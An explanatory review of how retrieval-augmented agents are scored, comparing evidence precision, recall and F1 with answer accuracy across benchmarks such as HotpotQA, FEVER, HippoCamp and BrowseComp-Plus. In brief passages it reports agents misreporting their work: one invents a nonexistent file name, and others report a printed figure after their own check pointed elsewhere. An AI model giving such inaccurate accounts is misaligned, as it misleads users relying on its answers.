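# Retrieval quality and answer accuracy in retrieval-augmented agents

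## How an agent's search and its answers are scored

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer many questions from what it learned in training. Training doesn't cover a receipt on someone's laptop or a bug in a company's private code, so developers give the model a search tool for questions like these. The result is called a retrieval-augmented agent. It searches a collection, such as personal files, web pages or a code repository, often over many steps, and answers from what it finds.

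Researchers who test these agents usually score both how many of the relevant documents the agent found and whether its answer was right. The two scores diverge surprisingly often. An agent can find the right documents and answer wrongly, and sometimes it answers correctly without having found them. Some of these mismatches come from the agent's behavior, and others come from how the scores are calculated, even when no model has misread anything.

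### From question to answer

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer one of them, an agent must find the former band of a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died just before the group's album "Apple" came out. A paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on the album "Return to Olympus" names Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer.

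An agent would begin by writing a query such as "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release". The search tool scores documents against the query and ranks them. Many current tools do this by turning the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranking passages by how closely their embeddings match the query's. A full ranking would be as long as the collection, so the tool returns only the top k results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, set k at 5. Each result was a snippet of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a second tool opened whole documents on request. In this set-up, the agent reads five snippets, perhaps opens the page on Mother Love Bone, sees Wood's name, searches again for Wood's earlier bands, and answers.

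*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent's search as a loop. At each turn, the model's input consists of the instructions, the question, and every earlier output and tool result in order. The model then chooses to search again, look more closely at something it has already found, or answer, so it alone decides when it has enough evidence. A useless snippet from the third search is still in the prompt when the model writes its answer after the thirtieth. Thirty searches is not an extreme figure, since GPT-5.4 averaged between 4.5 and 41.7 search calls per question in the paper's comparisons, depending on the collection and the software around the model.

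The candidate pool is everything the searches returned, before any selection. The reader is the model that writes the answer from the material in its prompt. In an agent, it is usually the same model that did the searching.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a search, somebody has to say what it should have found. Human annotators go through the collection and mark the documents that the answer needs, and these form the gold set. Call the gold set G and the set of documents the agent retrieved R. Then:

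- precision = (number of documents in both R and G) / (number in R)
- recall = (number of documents in both R and G) / (number in G)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that belong to the gold set, and recall is the share of the gold set that the agent retrieved. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. According to the textbook pages of Stanford's natural language processing group, F1 is preferable to an ordinary average because a search engine that returns every document always has a recall of 1, so its ordinary average would be at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, its F1 would be 0.02%.

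These definitions were designed for single searches and need some adjusting for agents. With a ranked list, the retrieved set is the top k results, so the choice of k limits the score however good the ranking is. If the gold set holds two files and the tool always returns five, precision cannot rise above 0.4. An agent that searches many times also accumulates results. If ten searches each bring five new files, the pool holds fifty, and even if both gold files are among them, precision is 0.04 and F1 about 0.08. Recall cannot fall as the pool grows, which is presumably one reason why tests of long-running web agents rely on it, though *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), where agents may run for up to 100 rounds, also defines F1.

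### Two agents, one question

Suppose a question can be answered only by using two gold files together. Agent A returns ten files, including both gold files. Agent B returns one gold file and nothing else.

| | Files returned | Gold files among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In the Mother Love Bone example, B's F1 is twice A's, but even a perfect reader that never guesses could not answer the question from what B retrieved. B has the paragraph that names Andrew Wood but nothing about his earlier band, while A has everything needed plus eight unnecessary files. If every question in a benchmark were like this one, the same reader would answer all of them correctly with A's method and none with B's, although A's average F1 would be 33% and B's 67%.

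If A returns both gold files, it beats B on F1 only when it returns three files or fewer in total, and it ties B at four. An agent that ran one search with k set to 5 and found both gold files would still score lower than B.

The example is artificial, but two 2018 benchmarks that scored evidence as well as answers produced similar results. *HotpotQA* required systems to return the supporting sentences along with the answer, and Yang and colleagues combined the two into a joint score. On the version of the test that mixed two gold paragraphs with eight distractors, the same pool agent A had, their own system gave the exact answer 45% of the time, but gave both the exact answer and exactly the right sentences only 12% of the time. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) required systems to label a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it. The best baseline's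 accuracy fell from 50.91% to 31.87% when a label counted only with correct evidence.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which the system with the highest evidence F1, 64.85%, finished fourth. Its precision was 92% and its recall was 50%. A team from University College London finished second with an evidence F1 of 34.97%, with 22% precision and 83% recall. The official ranking depended on finding complete evidence, which helps a high-recall system. But the UCL system also beat the fourth-placed system on label accuracy, which doesn't count evidence, by 67.6% to 61.1%.

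### Judging the answer

Answer accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so measuring it requires a rule for what counts as correct. For code, the rule can be a set of software tests that the repaired program must pass. For short factual answers, the oldest rule is exact match, which takes little compute but rejects right answers that are worded differently. Most current work on search agents uses another language model, the judge, to compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Vuong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge so that no model in their comparison graded its own answers.

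LLM judges are usually accurate, but they do make errors. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators agreed with a GPT-5.6-Sol judge on 90 to 93% of the answers from four leading models. A judge's errors can also lean in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, found 88.3% agreement between a judge and human graders. In another 10.8% of cases, the humans accepted an answer that the judge rejected, often because it was true but not specific enough. The model got 72% right according to the humans and 62% according to the judge. In a table of search and answer scores, a ten-point gap like this would look the same as an agent finding the evidence and then failing to use it.

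### Four outcomes

Putting the two scores together for a single question gives four cases.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold evidence found** | The agent read the evidence, or answered from training while the evidence sat unused | Missing second file, misreading, distractors, a point lost in the writing, a strict judge |
| **No gold evidence found** | Memory, a guess, or an equally good document that the annotators never marked | Bad queries, a weak search tool, a cut-off too shallow, a search that ran out of budget |

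Liu and colleagues call the bottom-right case a retrieval gap and the top-right case a utilization gap. They define a utilization gap as a wrong answer where the agent retrieved at least one gold document, so despite its name the category can include search failures. Agent B, for example, would be counted as failing to use its evidence, although its only problem was the missing file. Liu and colleagues handle this by separating wrong answers where the agent retrieved all the gold documents from those where it retrieved only some. Any count of utilization gaps without that split probably overstates how badly models read.

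Evidence can also drop out after the agent has read it. *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark of long professional research reports, has a checklist of points for each task. Across 24 tasks and seven models, it compared the checklist with both the material the agent had retrieved and the finished report. Of the points that the retrieved material covered in full, 47% were no longer fully covered in the report (*DRBench Pro*, 2026). The loss was worse for points that lay more steps away from the original question. Some of this is ordinary editing, since a report has to leave things out, but it also means an agent can go wrong even when it has found the evidence and understood it.

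The bottom-left case, a correct answer without the evidence, has two possible explanations. One is that the model answered from training. How likely that is depends on the questions. Vuong and colleagues tested one research model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard web-research questions. It got 4.58% right with no search tool and 80.12% with their full search system, so memory can explain few of its correct answers there.

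The other explanation for high accuracy with low recall is that the gold set is too narrow or that the collection repeats itself. Vuong and colleagues also ran 57 of these questions against a collection of 553 million web documents, many of which state the same facts. The gold set averages about 117 documents per question, and their best system reached 68.42% accuracy at 20.44% recall. The low recall does not show that the system guessed, because an agent needs only one good copy of a fact and the others just enlarge the denominator. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about personal files, reports accuracy above F1 for some agents and below it for others. This comparison also needs caution. Accuracy counts correctly answered questions and F1 averages an overlap between sets, so which is higher does not by itself show how an agent reached its answers.

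### Relevant, sufficient, minimal

Much of the confusion comes from using "relevant" to mean at least two things. A passage is relevant if it is about the right subject, while evidence is sufficient if it contains everything needed to derive the answer. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *SURE-RAG* that sufficiency is a property of a set of passages and cannot be judged one passage at a time. A program that scored the Mother Love Bone paragraph alone would rate it highly, and you could not tell from the score that the second paragraph was missing. To build their test sets, they take a question with full evidence and remove one necessary fact. The correct verdict then changes from "supported" to "insufficient", although every remaining passage is as relevant as before.

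Annotators don't all use the same criteria for "gold" documents. For BrowseComp-Plus, Liu and colleagues count an average of 6.1 documents per question that bear on the topic and 2.9 whose content is enough to derive the answer, and they call only the second group "gold". *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* lists 6.1 gold documents per question for the same benchmark. Gold-document recall can therefore have different denominators in the two studies.

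A minimal support set is a sufficient set that would no longer support the answer if anything were removed. Agent A's ten files are sufficient but far from minimal, and the example assumes that the two gold files among them are the minimal set. The minimal set is less clear for real questions. The paragraph on "Return to Olympus" mentions that Andrew Wood was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990, so a reader who saw only that paragraph could make a very good guess at Malfunkshun but couldn't confirm the detail about "Apple". Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the HotpotQA questions they sampled needed only one of the two paragraphs.

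A question can also have many minimal evidence sets. When Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for evidence on FEVER claims, one annotator added 34 sentences supporting the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, most of them entries from his list of films. Any one of them would be enough. An agent that returned just one would have complete and minimal evidence, but its recall would be 3% if the gold set consisted of all 34. FEVER's scoring avoids this problem by recording alternative minimal evidence sets for each claim and accepting any one that is complete. Most later benchmarks keep a single gold set per question, so a perfect F1 identifies minimal evidence only when the annotators' set is minimal and no other set of documents would have served.

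## Questions about personal files: the HippoCamp benchmark

HippoCamp is a benchmark of questions about the files on a personal computer, with a single gold set for each question. Yang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University (not the group that built HotpotQA) released it in April 2026. They scored nine systems on the files they found and on the answers they gave, and the two scores diverged. They concluded that an agent should narrow its findings to a minimal, sufficient set before it answers. The benchmark clearly shows the divergence but supports the advice much less strongly, partly because some of the argument relies on a table whose columns appear to be swapped.

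### Three users and 581 questions

The three users are fictional. Bei Weiwei is a graduate student who tutors and makes videos, Adam Turner works in law, and Victoria Anne Clarke is a senior financial analyst. Yang and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people about how they keep their files. They then combined contributors' files into three collections, one for each user, and replaced names and other identifiers with consistent pseudonyms. They also added some public legal and financial documents, because most such papers are kept off personal devices for confidentiality. The collections contain more than 2,000 files and total 42.4 gigabytes. About two-thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, while documents make up 80% of Adam's files and 84% of Victoria's.

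HippoCamp has 581 questions, and an agent sees only the files of the user whose question it is answering. Most are "factual retention" questions, where some file states or shows the answer. One asks whether the logo in a McDonald's video advertisement on the user's computer has as much clear space around it as the brand manual requires. The agent has to find the rule in the manual (a gap as wide as one leg of the Golden Arches) and then measure the gap in a frame of the video.

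The rest are profiling questions, which ask about a user's habits, preferences or ways of working. One asks how a user copes with exam stress. The answer is a morning run on most days but not Wednesdays, and the evidence is spread across a training plan, running logs, diary entries, a voice memo, chat messages about legal-aid work on Wednesdays, and a photo of running gear laid out the night before. The published percentages are consistent with 60 profiling questions, 20 per user, which leaves 521 factual ones. A gap of five percentage points on profiling is just three answers.

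For each question, annotators recorded the smallest set of files from which they could derive the answer. The benchmark's F1 compares that gold set with the files a system retrieved or cited. The gold set is one file for 354 questions and two files for another 59, but a few sets are very large. The question "How long was my last stay in Japan?" has 111 gold files. It's hard to see how all 111 could be necessary. If one file dated the arrival and another the departure, an agent could answer from those two, and its recall would be under 2%.

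The way Yang and colleagues chose contributors adds to this problem. They accepted a person's files only if at least two independent files supported each key personal fact. This makes answers easier to verify, but it also means a second file will often support an answer without belonging to the gold set, and an agent that relies on that file gets no credit for it.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged each system answer against the question and the reference answer, returning a yes or no and a score from 0 to 5. Its instructions were to accept paraphrases and harmless extra detail and to penalize missing key information. People audited a sample of the verdicts, but Yang and colleagues don't report an agreement rate.

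### What the nine systems found and answered

Two of the systems are fixed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipelines, in which a program fetches passages and a model writes an answer from them. Standard RAG searches once and answers once. Self-RAG has a model grade each passage for relevance and discard those that score low. If too few remain, it can rewrite the query and search again.

Three systems search repeatedly. One is Search-R1, a 2025 research model that learned to search in the middle of its reasoning. The other two use ReAct, a loop in which a model writes down a thought, runs a search, reads the results and repeats. One runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other on a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

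Three terminal agents had no search engine and instead used five commands, which list files or return a file's metadata, text, rendered image or original bytes. The last system, ChatGPT Agent Mode, is OpenAI's hosted product and used its own tools.

The scores cover all 581 questions and are in percent. F1 is averaged over questions, so it differs from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

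| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 28.9 | 34.5 | 29.9 | 55.9 |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 43.6 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 44.1 |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 19.0 | 24.1 | 33.6 |
| Standard RAG | 69.3 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| ReAct, Qwen | 49.8 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 25.3 |
| Self-RAG | 61.3 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| Search-R1 | 54.2 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 22.7 |
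| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Terminal agent, Qwen | 19.3 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

ReAct with Qwen had the highest retrieval F1 but answered only a quarter of the questions correctly. ChatGPT Agent Mode's F1 was seven points lower, yet it answered more than half correctly. Standard RAG had more than twice ChatGPT Agent Mode's recall but answered about half as many questions correctly. Across the nine systems, accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with F1, 0.24 with precision and 0.00 with recall. With only nine systems, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero.

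The model doing the reading seems to matter far more. Two of the terminal agents had the same five commands and differed only in the model. The one with GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower F1 than the one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered 256 questions correctly against 128. The difference is even larger on Adam's factual questions. Judged by F1, Search-R1 (58.0%) and ChatGPT Agent Mode (56.2%) found the right files about equally well, but Search-R1 answered 28.2% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 90.3%.

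ChatGPT Agent Mode was more accurate than Standard RAG, but it took about 13 minutes per question on average, compared with 5.5 seconds. Yang and colleagues let each system run within its own usual limits, so the table compares whole products rather than search strategies under equal conditions.

### Two kinds of divergence

On the factual questions, with each user's collection counting equally, ReAct with Qwen had an F1 of 43.1% but an accuracy of 28.5%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that it found relevant files but failed to turn them into correct answers. The GPT-5.2 terminal agent showed the opposite pattern on the same questions, with an F1 of 24.6% and an accuracy of 48.2%. They read this as a sign that it answered without the gold files, probably from what the model had learned in training.

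The results fit the first interpretation reasonably well. ReAct with Qwen averaged 54.6% recall and 26.7% accuracy on the 521 factual questions, so it must have retrieved at least part of the gold set for many questions that it still answered incorrectly.

The GPT-5.2 agent's F1 on the factual questions was low mainly because its precision was only 18.0%. Its recall was 47.6%, close to its accuracy of 45.7%. It touched many files, and the right ones were among them about as often as it answered correctly. These results don't show that it answered from memory, though it may sometimes have done so.

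ChatGPT Agent Mode is a better candidate for answering from memory, since it answered 56.8% of the factual questions correctly with a recall of 30.3%. Memory is a plausible explanation for questions about Walmart's or Apple's published accounts in Victoria's collection, but much less so for questions about Bei's cat photos. The agent may instead have used a file outside the gold set. It could also have read the gold file without listing it, because the benchmark counts the files a system retrieved or cited, and Yang and colleagues report that this system's outputs often left out file references.

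*GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about group conversations, offers another explanation for this pattern. On that benchmark, systems that answered correctly without retrieving the gold message typically pieced the answer together from other stored messages. Personal files overlap in a similar way. An email can repeat a calendar entry, and a draft can repeat most of the final version. A run with no files would have helped to show which answers came from the model's memory and which came from other files, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

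Pairing the two scores question by question would also help. *According to Me* (2026), which introduced ATM-Bench, a benchmark of personal emails, photos and videos, multiplies each question's answer score by its recall. A correct answer with none of the gold evidence then scores zero, as does a wrong answer with all of it. Unlike two separate averages, this shows whether a system had the files for the questions it answered correctly, though it still gives no credit for alternative evidence.

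### One question, four wrong answers

To explain the errors, Yang and colleagues examine how four systems answered a profiling question about what the user usually does each week for their health. The full answer draws on calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, text notes and emails, and each system got it wrong in a different way.

Standard RAG retrieved financial reports, including Walmart's 2017 annual filing, probably because company disclosures contain the word "health". It then concluded that the user's files held no relevant evidence. Search-R1 gave generic health advice even though relevant files were available. The GPT-5.2 terminal agent invented a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt", then said it couldn't open it. ChatGPT Agent Mode found real health records but attributed the user's routine to the pet.

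Yang and colleagues arrange these failures as stages of one pipeline: searching off target, avoiding the evidence, inventing evidence, attributing it to the wrong person, and skipping a final check. None of the systems had a last step that traced its answer back to particular files.

More careful selection of evidence could have helped at most two of the four systems. It would not have helped Standard RAG, whose results held no health records, or the terminal agent, which never opened a real one. Search-R1 might have done better with only the health files in its prompt, or it might still have given generic advice. ChatGPT Agent Mode already had the right records. Leaving out any files about the pet might have helped, but the system would first have had to tell the pet's files from the user's, and it failed at much the same judgment. A final check on whose routine the records described might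 have caught the mistake, which is a point in favor of Yang and colleagues' separate recommendation that agents should keep track of the people and animals in a user's files.

### The swapped columns

A second results table breaks the scores down by the abilities each question requires: search, perception (reading a document, slide, image or recording) and reasoning. Yang and colleagues rely heavily on this table, but its columns for profiling and factual questions appear to be swapped. Each cell below gives F1, then accuracy, in percent.

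| System | Profiling, main table | "Factual", ability table | Factual, main table | "Profiling", ability table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 10.8 / 5.0 | 10.1 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 25.3 | 34.2 / 22.1 |
| ReAct, Qwen | 11.8 / 13.5 | 11.7 / 14.2 | 43.1 / 28.5 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 11.1 / 30.0 | 11.9 / 31.1 | 24.6 / 48.2 | 20.5 / 39.2 |
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 21.0 / 48.3 | 22.4 / 46.1 | 35.3 / 62.8 | 24.7 / 46.9 |

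The two tables average in different ways, so small differences are normal, but their factual F1 scores differ by 6 to 31 points if the labels are taken at face value. For all nine systems, the F1 labeled "factual" in the ability table is within 1.4 points of the main table's F1 for profiling. A third table, in the appendix, agrees with the main one. As of April 2, 2026, the project's online leaderboard uses the same labels as the ability table and lists the same nine systems, the newest of which is GPT-5.2.

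This matters because the recommendation to choose a small set of evidence is based on the ability table. Yang and colleagues write that the search-focused systems had the highest F1 on profiling and the lowest accuracy, and infer that broad pools of files add noise that the model can't filter out afterwards. In the main table, however, Search-R1 had the lowest profiling F1 of all nine systems, and ReAct with Qwen was also near the bottom. ChatGPT Agent Mode had the highest F1 and was also the most accurate. The main table's profiling results therefore don't show the pattern behind the recommendation.

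In the appendix, no system's recall on profiling questions exceeds 20.5%, and Search-R1's is 7.6%. Yang and colleagues say that Search-R1 had the health files available but avoided committing to them, which may be true of the one question they examined. A simpler explanation for its 5% accuracy across profiling questions is that it rarely found the relevant files. Low recall could matter less on these questions, since five of a user's thirty running logs may be enough to establish a habit. Either way, the profiling results don't show systems retrieving many relevant files and then failing to use them.

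Yang and colleagues also call perception the most universal bottleneck on profiling questions, because every system had low accuracy on questions that need it, from 5.7% for the Qwen terminal agent to 28.5% for ChatGPT Agent Mode. If the columns are swapped, these results are for factual questions, and on the actual profiling questions every system did better on perception items than on search items. The claim would then apply to factual questions, which make up about nine-tenths of the benchmark and show the same pattern across all nine systems.

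ChatGPT Agent Mode's perception score of 28.5% is based on the share of correct final answers to questions that involve reading each type of file. The shares are averaged with equal weight, so a rare and difficult format such as video counts as much as ordinary documents. An agent that never found the file also scores the same as one that misread it, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT Agent Mode misread most of what it opened.

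Differences between the users give some independent support to the idea that reading is hard. ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 90.3% of Adam's factual questions correctly and 31.2% of Bei's. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to Bei's informal files, which are full of friends and family who are easy to confuse, rather than to the subject matter. But most of Bei's files are also images, video and audio, and the comparison can't separate the effect of file type from that of informality. The ordering of the users by difficulty is also less general than they suggest. Adam's questions were the easiest for all nine systems, but four of the weaker systems did slightly better on Bei's questions than on Victoria's.

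### Did broad pools cause the errors?

The inference about noise could still be right, even if the table behind it is mislabeled. Overall, ReAct with Gemini had a recall of 74.5% and an accuracy of 33.6%, and irrelevant files distracting the model could help explain that gap. The best system is also the one that Yang and colleagues describe as continuing to list folders, open files and narrow down its evidence.

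The nine systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. ChatGPT Agent Mode and Search-R1, for example, differ in model, tools, running time and breadth of search. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two systems built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct and the terminal agent. ReAct searched more broadly, with a recall of 74.5% and a precision of 19.0%, compared with 31.5% and 25.7% for the terminal agent. ReAct answered 195 questions correctly and the terminal agent 128.

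With the same model, ReAct, which searched more broadly, answered 67 more questions correctly than the terminal agent. That difference is much too large to be luck, but the tools also differed, since ReAct had a search engine and the terminal agent had to navigate by listing folders. The result is consistent with missing evidence hurting accuracy more than irrelevant files do. It doesn't show that the irrelevant files were harmless, because ReAct might have done even better with the same gold files and fewer others. On the 60 profiling questions alone, the terminal agent answered 15 correctly and ReAct answered 12, but that difference is too small to mean much.

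No system in the comparison selected a sufficient set of evidence before answering. Self-RAG came closest, because it discards passages that a model grades as irrelevant. It used the same document store as Standard RAG and had higher precision (24.5% against 21.7%), but its recall was lower (61.3% against 69.3%) and it answered fewer questions correctly (138 against 160). Profiling questions accounted for 10 of that 22-question difference, with Self-RAG answering 6 of 60 correctly and Standard RAG 16.

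This is only mild evidence against filtering. Self-RAG could also rewrite its queries, so filtering wasn't the only thing that changed. Its filter graded passages one at a time, so it couldn't assess whether a set of them was sufficient. Such a filter is particularly unsuited to profiling questions. A single entry in a running log is weak evidence of how someone copes with stress, so a grader could reasonably reject every entry and lose the pattern.

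HippoCamp identifies the gold files for each question, so a researcher could give one model those files alone, then the same files mixed with whatever else a search returned, and compare the answers. Other researchers have run controlled experiments like this on other kinds of text, but Yang and colleagues report none, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from noise and how much from weak reading.

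### Reading personal records without having to search

A few other benchmarks of personal data include part of that test. *ScrapMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for assistants that run on a user's own device, reports results on ATM-Bench, whose records cover about four years and include 6,741 emails, 3,759 images and 533 videos. As an upper bound, it also reports an oracle test, which gives the reader model the gold evidence directly so that search cannot cause errors. The reader, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, is a small model that can take in images, and it scored 70.0 out of 100. It did best on questions with numeric answers (81.8) and worst on open-ended questions (61.9).

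The reader therefore still lost about 30 points when it already had the selected evidence, so better selection could not recover them. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, as the earlier trouble with judges suggests. The same Qwen model runs the weakest terminal agent in HippoCamp's main table, which did its own searching and got 11.7% right. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so the gap between 70% and 11.7% doesn't measure the accuracy lost to search, but it does make it less likely that poor reading was that agent's only problem.

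Even with the right evidence, models answer less accurately when questions need harder reasoning. *MemEye* (2026) tests memory for long conversations that contain images. With the gold passages and original images in its prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.673 out of 1 on questions about a single fact, 0.601 on questions that relate several facts, and 0.558 on questions where later information updates or contradicts earlier information. Many of HippoCamp's profiling questions involve exceptions and changing schedules, so they look more like the last group than the first.

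*MemEye* also compared text-only gold evidence with versions that included the images. Including the images raised scores by 0.122 when the decisive evidence was the general scene and by 0.298 when it was a small visual detail. HippoCamp's terminal agents saw an image only if they requested it with a separate command. An agent could therefore open the right file as text, get a perfect retrieval score, and never see the detail the question was about.

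None of HippoCamp's nine systems uses a model released in 2026, and newer models' results differ in part. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on a simulated desktop whose 17 web applications contain data for one character, Michael Scott from the television series "The Office". Its closest match to profiling is a group of 11 tasks in which the agent has to infer an unstated habit from many records, such as how much the user usually tips. Anthropic's Claude Opus completed 82% of these perfectly and GPT-5.5 completed 45%. Opus scored 54% on looking up single personal facts.

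For the strongest model in that test, inferring a habit was easier than looking up a fact, the reverse of ChatGPT Agent Mode's results on HippoCamp. With 11 tasks, 82% is nine successes, so the comparison between models is shaky. The records are also stored in tidy applications instead of a jumble of photos and voice memos. Still, the result suggests that HippoCamp's low profiling scores reflect the models tested and the files used more than a lasting limit on what agents can infer about people.

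Reading errors have been harder to eliminate. *TreasuryQA Bench* (October 2026) tests ten agents, some running on models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, on an archive of scanned financial records. The agents typically find the right volume by its file name and pass it to a document-reading tool within a minute, but misread digits are the most common failure for seven of the ten. Selecting a smaller set of documents would not help an agent that already has the right page and misreads a 3 as an 8.

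Agents make some errors after reading the page correctly. In seven tasks the printed figure is wrong, which an agent can discover by checking it against the totals. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 41% at the others. In 30 of the failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway.

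## Web research on a fixed collection: six agents on BrowseComp-Plus

HippoCamp compared whole products, so a high score could come from the model, the tools or the time allowed. BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, uses a fixed collection and lets researchers change the model or the search tool while keeping the other the same. Its results mostly contradict the HippoCamp diagnosis that agents find enough evidence but fail to pick out the answer from irrelevant files. Missing evidence is the larger problem for most agents on BrowseComp-Plus, though the balance depends on what counts as having found a document.

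### The questions and their evidence

BrowseComp is an OpenAI set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short, easy to check and hard to find. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread".

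The original questions come without documents, so agents answer them from the live web, which changes constantly. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and that a person could answer the whole question from them. This left 830 of the original questions. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that Google returned for fragments of each question. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words.

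The annotators applied two labels. Evidence documents, about six per question, support the clues. Gold documents, about three per question, are the evidence documents that contain the final answer, even if only implicitly. In the bread example, the profile pages of two authors are evidence, but only the publication's page is gold.

Liu and colleagues say the gold documents are sufficient to derive the answer, but the annotators' rule doesn't support a claim that strong. For example, the publication's page contains the right title, but an agent that has only this page may not be able to confirm that one author worked in West Bengal. So an agent can have a gold document without being able to tell that it contains the answer. The labels are also incomplete. In the 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some unlabeled documents may contain relevant information, as is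 common in collections this large.

### The same model with a better search tool

The best-known result from 2025 compares two search tools. BM25 is a standard keyword method that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with more weight on rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is an embedding model from Alibaba. When Chen and colleagues switched GPT-5 from BM25 to the embedding model, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and its recall of evidence documents from 61.7% to 79.0%, with slightly fewer searches. Every other model they tried with both tools also became more accurate, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1%.

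Since only the search tool changed, better search must have caused most of these gains. But the embedding model probably also returned fewer useless documents, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of finding more evidence.

The advantage of embeddings was less general than it had looked. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, tuned BM25 for long documents and gave the agent separate tools for searching, browsing results and reading. GPT-5 then reached 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% its earlier run with embeddings scored under the same judge. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. The original BM25 set-up had apparently failed to show the agent much of the evidence that keyword search could find.

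### Six agents with one search tool

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, giving six models with downloadable weights the same search tool. Every agent searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B through the same software, saw five results per search and could open whole documents. A run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold recall (%) | Difference (points) | Median searches | Runs with no answer (%) |
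|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 33 | 12.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 12.0 | 30 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 19 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 6.8 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 9.0 | 22 | 16.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 4.6 | 14 | 9.8 |

Gold recall was higher than accuracy for every agent, by 4.6 to 14.0 points. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that each agent found more evidence than it turned into correct answers. That's plausible, but the gap between the two averages doesn't prove it, because an agent that finds one of two gold documents and answers wrongly still scores 50% recall on that question.

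Accuracy was much more closely related to recall than to the number of searches. Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with recall, measured as the share of evidence documents found in the first 25 searches, and 0.16 with the length of the final prompt. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest with a median of 33.

The correlation of 0.99 rests on only six agents. It stayed at 0.96 or higher when the 830 questions were resampled, so the choice of questions matters little, but this doesn't test whether a seventh agent would fit the line. Stronger models probably write better queries and also read better, so recall could partly reflect general ability. Raising recall also doesn't always raise accuracy much. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that, for agents given a misleading hint, longer result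 lists increased gold recall by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5.

### Evidence never found, and evidence found but not used

Liu and colleagues sorted each agent's errors into retrieval gaps, where no gold document ever appeared in its search results, and utilization gaps, where at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors for five of the six agents, but utilization gaps made up 52.0% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 was almost exactly as accurate as DeepSeek V4 Pro, most of whose errors were retrieval gaps, so two agents with similar accuracy may need different improvements.

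In 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the search found no evidence document, so the agent never reached the right topic. In the rest, it found pages about some of the clues but no page with the answer.

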